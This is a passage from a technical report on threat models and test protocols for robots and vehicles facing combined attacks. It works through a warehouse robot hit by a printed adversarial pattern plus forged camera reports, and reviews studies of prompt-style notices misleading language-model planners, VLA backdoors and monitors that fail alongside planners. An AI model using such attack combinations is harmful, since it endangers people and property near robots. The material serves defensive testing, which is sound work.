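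Considering severity narrows these combinations further. The robot halts when its own camera and the ceiling camera disagree, and an ordinary program compares them, so no notice can override the halt. Five of the six pairs leave at least one camera reporting the pallet correctly, so the worst they can cause is a halt or a delivery to the wrong place. Only the sixth pair, the pattern and the forged report, can cause a collision. Two of the triples add a spoken order or a notice to this pair to bring the robot into the aisle at the right time. They are worth testing only if the robot seldom drives there, since each extra step takes the attacker more effort and can fail.

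The number of combinations also depends on which surfaces an attacker can reach after a successful first step. If a notice could make the language model open a remote maintenance session, the contractor might also reach the memory, world state, task plan, action interfaces and execution control. Nine reachable surfaces give 36 pairs and 84 triples. Removing the language model's access to the maintenance function would eliminate most of these combinations.

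The threat model for a robot that has a memory should include that memory, even though few of the attack studies that Liu and colleagues counted cover context and memory.

### The completed model for the warehouse robot

| Entry | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The robot hits an empty pallet at more than 1 metre per second and drops its load |
| Access | The attacker can place objects and notices, speak to the robot and send messages over the staff Wi-Fi, but can't reach the robot's internal network |
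| Knowledge | The attacker knows the public detector that the robot's maker started from, the format of the ceiling camera's reports and the rule about disagreement, but not the detector's final parameters |
| Joint budget | One person, one week, a printer, a laptop and ten attempts |
| Timing | False reports must arrive throughout the last 2.7 seconds of the approach |
| Feedback | The attacker can watch the robot but can't read its logs |
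| Persistence | The pattern works until someone removes it, and the false reports stop when the laptop leaves |
| Trusted | Lidar, wheel sensors, motor controller and the program that compares the cameras |

The contractor's plausible attack is to hide the pallet with a printed pattern and forge the ceiling camera's report. This robot's lidar is trustworthy but doesn't help, because it scans a flat plane above an empty pallet, which is only about 15 centimetres high.

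Suppose the pattern works on 60% of approaches and the forgery on 80%, independently of each other. Both then work on 48% of approaches. On another 44%, exactly one works, the cameras disagree and the robot halts. If staff find the pattern after the first halt, the attacker's chance of causing a collision before that is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.44), or about 52%. If they just restart the robot each time, the chance of at least one collision in ten attempts is

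1 − 0.52¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

This assumes the attempts are independent, but a pattern that fails once may well fail again. Even so, how staff respond to a halt may matter more than a modest improvement to the detector.

The model can exclude the covert attack, which hides altered motor commands behind matching false readings, because the contractor can't reach the commands or the robot's internal readings. An attacker with that access could drive the robot into the pallet without hiding anything, since the chosen outcome doesn't require concealment. But the exclusion applies only to this attacker and this outcome. A maintenance technician who wanted to damage goods unnoticed for months would have the access and a reason to hide the errors. The model should include the reason for each exclusion, so someone can reconsider it if the robot or its users change.

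### What existing security frameworks provide

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes two catalogues that can help fill in these entries. The first, ATLAS, lists techniques for attacking AI systems. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) gives its scope as machine-learning pipelines, applications built on language models, and agents. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, including attacks on agents, and a move to monthly updates. An engineer can use ATLAS to find possible attacks on the warehouse robot's detector or planner, but still has to work out whether a wrong output would move the wheels.

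EMB3D is a threat model for embedded devices, the small computers built into machines. According to MITRE's *EMB3D Background*, the model links threats to a device's properties, so a team can describe the motor controller and get a list of threats to it. MITRE sorts the countermeasures into three tiers, which help manufacturers judge how hard each is to deploy. Help Net Security's *EMB3D Threat Model* includes cars, autonomous systems and unmanned aircraft among the fields where the model is relevant. But a list for each device doesn't show what happens when two devices give the planner matching false information.

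Under ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, the manufacturer describes possible attack paths and rates the damage and feasibility of each. It can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. These factors are similar to the entries for budget, knowledge and timing. The standard doesn't explain how a ghost car passes through a tracker, so the manufacturer also needs something like the error-propagation graph.

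IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial automation, fits the warehouse more closely. It divides a plant into zones and the communication channels between them, and sets security levels according to the attacker's means and skill. This helps define the attacker's access and what remains trusted. MITRE has also mapped EMB3D's countermeasures to the component requirements in part 4-2. But the robot reads a notice on a shelf through its camera, and a diagram of network channels would probably leave that path out.

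### The attacker with access everywhere

One objection to a threat model with this many entries is that it makes it easy to give the attacker a little more access at every layer, until the attacker controls every sensor and command and every software defence looks useless. The objection is partly valid, because a test under those assumptions can't distinguish a good defence from a bad one.

A more useful test finds the least access an attacker needs to defeat each defence. If the warehouse robot relied on its own camera alone, a printed pattern would be enough. With the ceiling camera, the attacker also has to forge reports over the Wi-Fi. If the ceiling camera signs its reports, the attacker needs its signing key or a second pattern that works from above. If a low-mounted distance scanner were wired directly to the brakes, the attacker would also have to blind the scanner or tamper with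 the wiring. An attacker with access to everything defeats all four designs, so testing only against that attacker wouldn't show that each design is harder to defeat than the one before.

Some defences still work when an attacker controls all the software. A speed limit built into the motor hardware, for example, holds whatever commands the robot's programs send.

Assuming that an attacker has too little access is also a mistake. In the contractor's threat model, the robot's internal messages are out of reach. The owner of a Unitree G1 EDU might have assumed the same before a researcher disclosed an unprotected bridge to that robot's internal messages. Someone should therefore try to reach the internal network from the staff Wi-Fi before it is listed as inaccessible.

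## How should a complete robot or vehicle be tested against combined attacks?

The contractor's threat model singles out one combination, a printed pattern on the pallet and a forged report from the ceiling camera. Only an experiment can show how often that pair ends in a collision. A sensible order of work is:

1. Measure how well the robot does its ordinary tasks without any attack.
2. Test each attack alone.
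3. Test the combinations that the threat model selects.
4. Let the attacker adapt to the full set of defences.
5. Repeat the first four steps in closed loop, so that each movement changes what the robot senses next.
6. Confirm the most important results on real hardware, with physical safeguards.

The steps that need the fewest resources come first, and each provides a baseline for the next. But a tester following this order might discard every attack that does nothing dangerous in step 2, and so never try a pair that is dangerous only in combination. In the warehouse, either attack alone only makes the robot halt. The tester should therefore choose the combinations from the threat model before looking at the results for single attacks.

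### Ordinary performance comes first

Robots with language-model planners often fail even when nobody attacks them. In the simulated kitchen where Nagaraja and colleagues tested false contamination notices, a single robot completed its three tasks in 70%, 40% and 20% of runs, respectively, without an attack. If a tester counted every failure as the attacker's success, an attack that did nothing would appear to succeed in 80% of runs on the third task.

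Liu and colleagues recommend testing every kind of attack on the same set of tasks, those the robot completes when it is not attacked. This helps only if the tester runs each task several times before selecting it. Suppose a robot has a 70% chance of completing any given task. The tester runs each task once, keeps the successes and repeats them under an attack that has no effect. About 30% fail, so the attack appears to have a 30% success rate. Repeating the selected tasks without the attack as well would expose the error.

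Five harmless runs are too few to establish a baseline success rate. Nagaraja and colleagues report that teams of robots completed the first kitchen task in two of five such runs (40%), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The researchers treat these figures as reference points rather than firm estimates.

### Success in the plan and success in the world

An attack on a robot with a planner can succeed at two different points, and Liu and colleagues define a rate for each. With N test runs, the planning-stage and execution-stage success rates are

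P-ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[pᵢ satisfies G]

E-ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[xᵢ satisfies G]

G is the attacker's goal, pᵢ the plan in run i, and xᵢ the final state of the physical surroundings. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that in 200 runs, an attack alters the plan as the attacker intends in 120 and produces the intended physical outcome in 30. The planning rate is 60% and the execution rate is 15%. If all 30 of those runs began with an altered plan, a quarter of the altered plans took effect and something stopped the other 90.

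The logs have to record what stopped each plan. For example, the safety filter might have blocked 40 of the plans, a disagreement between cameras might have halted the robot in 20 cases, and the robot might have dropped the box or got stuck in the last 30. Those last 30 failures shouldn't count as successful defence, because a more capable robot would have carried out those plans as well, and the execution rate would have been 30%. Many of the failed attempts in Robocurve's tests were probably of this kind.

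The execution rate can also be higher than the planning rate. An attacker who forges speed commands leaves the plan untouched, so the planning rate is zero even though the robot drives into a shelf. For a VLA, which may produce no plan, the tester can record the commanded movements instead.

Vision tests should also measure detector errors separately from driving errors, because an attack can often fool the detector without making the car miss its stop, as the stop-sign experiment showed.

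Physical outcomes also differ in severity. Feng and colleagues adapt a five-grade scale from an industry proposal by DARKNAVY, the firm that took over a humanoid robot by voice. The warehouse examples in this table are illustrations.

| Grade | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Detectable error in data or a model, with no effect on the task | The detector misses the pallet once and the tracker keeps it |
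| S2 | The task suffers but can recover, with no unsafe movement | The robot halts and delivers late |
| S3 | Limited unintended movement inside the safety limits, which normal controls can stop | The robot wanders within its permitted zone |
| S4 | Breach of the safety limits, imminent danger, or minor injury or damage | The robot hits an empty pallet |
| S5 | Severe injury, death or comparable irreversible harm | The robot crushes a person |

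They recommend reporting the highest grade that a tester can reproduce, and labelling any worse outcome that the tester only expects as a projection. They also recommend recording separately whether an emergency stop failed, since a robot may cause no injury during a test only because nobody was standing nearby.

### How to detect an interaction

If two attacks succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and don't affect each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is

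1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two attacks work 5% and 8% of the time and act independently, at least one should work in 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or 12.6%, of runs. If the attacker gets the desired outcome in 40% of runs when using both, the attacks evidently reinforce each other.

The 12.6% figure is correct only if the two attacks succeed independently of each other. If both work mainly in the same dark aisle, their successes overlap and the expected rate is lower, with a minimum of 8%. If they work in different places, it rises to as much as 13%, the sum of the two rates. Unless the attacks interact, the combined rate can't exceed that sum except by chance. A result well above 13% is therefore stronger evidence of an interaction than one slightly above 12.6%.

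The number of runs also matters. With 200 runs of each kind, a measured 5% could be a true rate of 2% to 9%, and a measured 8% could be 5% to 13%. If the two attacks acted independently, the upper ends of those ranges would give a combined rate of about 21%. A measured combined rate of 40% would therefore be convincing evidence that the attacks interact, but independent attacks could explain a rate of 18%.

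The tester must also choose the outcome carefully, as the warehouse pair shows. The results below for the four conditions again assume that the pattern works on 60% of approaches and the forgery on 80%.

| Condition | Collides | Halts | Drives round the pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Pattern only | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Forged report only | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Both | 48% | 44% | 8% |

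If the two attacks acted independently, the pair would cause no collisions, but it causes them 48% of the time. If the tester instead counts any disturbance of the task as a success, the single attacks succeed 60% and 80% of the time. Two independent attacks with those rates would succeed 92% of the time together, which is exactly the pair's rate, so the results no longer show the most dangerous interaction in the warehouse.

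For a fair comparison, the pallet in the run without the pattern should carry an ordinary poster of the same size, because any large print might confuse the detector. Each single attack should also get the same total budget as the pair. If an attacker spends a week on each half of a combination, a pattern optimised for the full two weeks might have done better by itself.

Testing many combinations produces some false discoveries. If a tester checks six pairs of attacks that do not interact and accepts a 5% risk of error for each, the chance of seeing at least one apparent interaction is about 26%. The tester should therefore retest any pair that appears to interact, using a fresh set of runs.

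### Published comparisons of single and combined attacks

*Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, by Zhou, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, is the study closest in name to a cross-layer test. Presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, it covers attacks on perception, communication and reasoning, but its agents had no bodies. A coordinating agent and six specialised ones, with 13 software tools between them, answered questions about photographs, such as what animal a woman was riding.

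The researchers drew 5,984 pairs of images and questions from an existing collection and tested five models with three ways of organising the agents' reasoning. They measured an attack's success rate only on questions that the agents had answered correctly without the attack. In the most vulnerable setting, the best attack on perception succeeded 60.8% of the time, the best on communication 65.0%, and the best on reasoning 78.3%.

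Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the most fragile layer, but their comparison doesn't hold the attacker's access constant. Someone who can insert false steps into an agent's reasoning is already inside the system, while someone who alters a photograph may not be. A high attack success rate at a layer few attackers can reach may therefore matter less than a moderate rate at a layer anyone can reach.

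In the main experiments, each attack enters at a single layer. The only combined attack alters both the image and the text, which both belong to the perception layer. The table compares its success rate with the rate expected if the two alterations acted independently, for the smallest model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) and for GPT-4o. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and acting, Plan-and-Solve agents write a plan first, and Reflexion agents review their own attempts.

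| Setting | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack | Independence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen-7B | 57.7% | 55.2% | 60.8% | 81.0% |
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 41.8% | 38.2% | 43.2% | 64.0% |
| Plan-and-Solve, Qwen-7B | 46.8% | 53.3% | 59.8% | 75.2% |
| Plan-and-Solve, GPT-4o | 29.5% | 35.3% | 38.7% | 54.4% |
| Reflexion, Qwen-7B | 47.2% | 47.8% | 51.2% | 72.4% |
| Reflexion, GPT-4o | 43.0% | 42.7% | 34.5% | 67.3% |

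The joint attack beat both single attacks in 13 of the 15 settings, but by at most 6.8 percentage points, and it was well below the independence figure in all 15. The study's results therefore provide little support for its conclusion that disturbances of images and text "amplify through fusion."

The results also don't prove that the two halves of the joint attack interfere with each other. Some questions are probably easy to spoil by any method, so the single attacks would succeed on many of the same ones. The joint attack also uses different methods from the single attacks. It edits the picture and adds misleading wording, whereas they put instructions into the image or the text. To measure the interaction, the researchers would have to run each half of the joint attack separately.

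*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) comes closer to testing a complete vehicle. Khan and Hasan inserted a false car or pedestrian at the same position in both the camera image and the lidar data of 400 recorded road scenes. The perception software reported the nonexistent object in 342 scenes, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians, which return fewer lidar points.

An attack counted as successful if the software confidently detected an object of the intended type in the intended place, and no vehicle braked in response. The researchers also edited recorded data instead of shining lasers at sensors, so they skipped the hardest part for a real attacker, which is making both false signals arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other while the car moves. The 85.5% success rate doesn't by itself show that agreement between the sensors fooled the software. PointPillars,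 the detector at the end of the pipeline, was originally designed for lidar alone, so the false lidar points might have been enough. Checking this requires a test with the same false points and an unaltered image.

Studies of software without bodies add a little more evidence. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that removing either the text or the image half of a joint attack weakened it. Each half therefore contributes, but this would also be true of two attacks that work independently. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) tested a defence for teams of question-answering agents under two pairs of attacks. In one arrangement of the team, accuracy without a defence fell from 90% to 78% under one pair and 75% under the other, while the new defence kept it at 87% under both. The researchers also point out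 that some attacks can't run together because their mechanisms conflict, so testers should check that a pair is feasible before running it hundreds of times.

Yan and colleagues ran combined attacks on a simulated robot arm, but one patch alone already made every trial fail, so their results can't show whether combining attacks raises the failure rate.

None of these experiments tests attacks on two layers of a moving robot separately and then together. The belief that combined attacks reinforce each other in practice therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how systems work, as in the warehouse example, and on a few results from question-answering software.

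### Adapting the attack and closing the loop

After the fixed attacks, testers should let the attacker adapt, since most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* failed only at that stage. The attacker must face all the defences at once, with the knowledge and feedback that the threat model allows. For the contractor, this means ten attempts while watching the robot from a distance. Testers should report both the success rate per attempt and the chance of at least one success in ten. They should measure the attack on scenes that were not used to tune it.

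Closed-loop testing can start before anyone has built a working attack. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) inserted errors into the information that a simulated car's perception software passes to its planner. The car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. The team ran 8,695 simulations without errors and 9,661 with them.

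Five kinds of error significantly raised the odds of a collision: missed objects, a blind region, nonexistent objects, delay, and a drift in the angle at which objects appeared. A drift in a straight line did not, but it reduced the safety margin by shrinking the smallest distance between the car and the nearest vehicle. A tester who counted only collisions would have rated that error harmless. Recording the smallest distance in every run takes no extra work and reveals such effects with fewer runs.

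These were artificial faults at one junction, so we can't tell from them whether an attacker could produce the same errors. But testers can use the method to learn which errors would be worth an attacker's effort. The team's software can also insert several kinds of error at once, so testers could use it to screen combinations without much work.

A test on real hardware isn't always closed-loop. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three path-predicting models on an Audi Q8 as it drove through junctions in Ingolstadt. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users. Without an attack, all three predicted the car's path with an average error below 0.08 metres. Small calculated changes to these numbers moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres.

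For safety, the researchers didn't connect the predictions to the car's controls. The test used real sensors and real traffic, but because the car never followed a false path, the researchers couldn't tell from its next readings whether the model would have corrected itself. The attack on the Audi also assumed that the intruder could already write to the state estimate. Nascimento and colleagues tested a complete loop, but without real sensors. A full test needs both a complete loop and real sensors.

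### What a simulator leaves out

Feng and colleagues note that simulators tend to assume calibrated sensors, limited noise, a fixed delay, motors that do exactly what the software commands, and simple contact between objects. On a real robot, messages arrive late and parts wear, so attacks may succeed more or less often and protective systems may react more slowly. Several of the camera attacks in *Phantom Menace*, for example, did far more damage on a real robot arm than in simulation.

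Simulators also make recovery look easy. A simulated robot that has knocked over a shelf starts the next run with the shelf upright. Feng and colleagues warn against counting such resets as recovery, because staff in a real warehouse have to clear the aisle, replace the goods and perhaps repair the robot.

Liu and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage between the simulator and the complete robot. The tester would print the pattern, photograph it from several distances under the warehouse's actual lamps, and check whether the detector still misses the pallet. If the detector finds the pallet, a collision test with that pattern would waste time, although an attacker might print a better pattern.

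For the final stage, they recommend safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets, and an emergency stop that is independent of the robot. Low speed protects the testers, but an attack that fails in a slow test may succeed at working speed. At 0.5 metres per second, the warehouse robot has 80 control cycles in the last four metres to detect the pallet, instead of the usual 27. With a foam pallet in an empty hall, the robot can run at its normal speed until impact.

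The tester needs a rule for runs that end with someone pressing the emergency stop. Leaving them out would hide the worst cases, because those are the runs in which the robot's own defences had not yet reacted. Counting them all as collisions could overstate the collision rate, since the robot might still have braked. Recording them as a separate outcome lets readers calculate the rate either by excluding these runs or by counting them as collisions.

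### How many runs are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So if the attack never succeeds in 300 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a success.

This limit applies only to the attacks and conditions tested, so it doesn't cover a pattern that nobody tried or the same pattern in a brighter aisle. Repeating one scene also adds less evidence than it seems to. If the 300 runs are ten layouts run 30 times each, and every run of a layout has the same result, the tester has in effect made ten observations. Ten observations without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

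Running this many trials on hardware is slow. The contractor's six pairs of attacks at 300 runs each would need 1,800 runs, or 150 hours at five minutes per run, and that doesn't include combinations of three attacks or an attacker who adapts. It makes more sense to run thousands of trials in simulation, then use the hardware to test the few combinations that could cause serious harm, along with some that looked harmless, to check for failures the simulator didn't reproduce.

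### Testing the defence as well as the attack

A robot that never moves is safe from nearly every attack on its plans. Liu and colleagues measure a defence's benefit as the fall in the attack's success rate,

ΔASR = ASR₀ − ASR_d

where ASR₀ is the rate without the defence and ASR_d the rate with it. They add that a tester must also report what the defence costs in ordinary work, including completed tasks, false stops, delay and how often the defence intervenes. A defence that cuts the attack rate from 40% to 2% may still be a bad choice if it also halts one harmless delivery in five.

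Occasional long delays can be dangerous even when the average delay is short. Suppose a plan checker takes 50 milliseconds on average but half a second in one check out of a hundred. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 centimetres during the slow check. Feng and colleagues therefore want tests of protected communication to report missed deadlines and variation in timing as well as the average delay.

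Recovery needs a separate test in which the attack stays in place after the robot stops. A robot that recovers well would take another route, tell the staff why it stopped, and treat the camera that missed the patterned pallet as unreliable until someone has checked it. A robot that restarts by itself and drives at the same pallet has not recovered.

The last measurement is how independent the monitors are of the planner. Liu and colleagues ask researchers to state whether an attack on the planner can also reach the monitor, for example because both use the same model family or the same world state. A tester can check this by comparing the planner's and monitor's failures in each run. If a monitor misses 10% of bad plans overall but 50% of those caused by a printed notice, the notice is probably causing both the planner and the monitor to fail.

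Agreement between several agents is weak evidence for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues found that in 58.8% of the failures that perception attacks caused in their question-answering teams, several agents gave the same or compatible wrong answers. A vote among those agents would often have confirmed the error.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Three public benchmarks cover parts of this protocol. SafeAgentBench gives an agent dangerous tasks and tests whether it plans them. Feng and colleagues report that some tasks state the danger openly, some describe it abstractly, and some hide it in a long series of steps, and that agents rarely refused. IS-Bench works in closed loop and tests whether an agent deals with hazards at the right moment, including hazards that appear while it is working. *AttackVLA* (2025) collects attacks on vision-language-action models, including backdoors planted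 during training and altered inputs during use, and tests them in simulation and on real robots.

| Benchmark | Main question | What a combined test would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Does the agent plan a dangerous task? | False sensor readings, messages and state estimates |
| IS-Bench | Does the agent handle hazards in time? | An attacker who causes or hides the hazard |
| AttackVLA | Can an attack control or disrupt the model? | The network, the middleware and separate safety filters |

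None of the three benchmarks covers a forged report from a ceiling camera, so a good score on all of them would still leave the warehouse pair untested. Adding up the scores wouldn't help either, because the benchmarks use different tasks and robots. Liu and colleagues propose a single set of tasks on which researchers would run every kind of attack, from spoken orders to false messages between robots, and log the model, the plan, the movement and the physical result. Their proposal lists the kinds of attack separately, but with shared tasks and logs, a tester could also run two together and calculate their interaction.

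### Whether anyone requires combined tests

SABER, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, aims to build a specialised team for attacking military systems that use AI, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. Its methods include physical attacks, attacks on AI models, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. A team with all these skills could carry out combined tests that a vision laboratory or a network-security firm could not. But SABER is a research programme and places no duty on companies that make warehouse robots or cars.

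For road vehicles, United Nations Regulation No. 155, which took effect in 2021, comes closest to requiring tests against combined attacks. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks from a vehicle's individual parts and their interactions, and to test whether their security measures work. It doesn't specify which attacks to combine, so a manufacturer could test the camera and the network separately. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations.

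The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers many industrial robots, and most of its duties are due to apply from January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious interference that could create a hazard, but it does not specify a test with simultaneous attacks. Manufacturers must judge in their own risk assessments whether a patterned pallet combined with a forged camera report is reasonably foreseeable, at least until a technical standard or a court decides otherwise.
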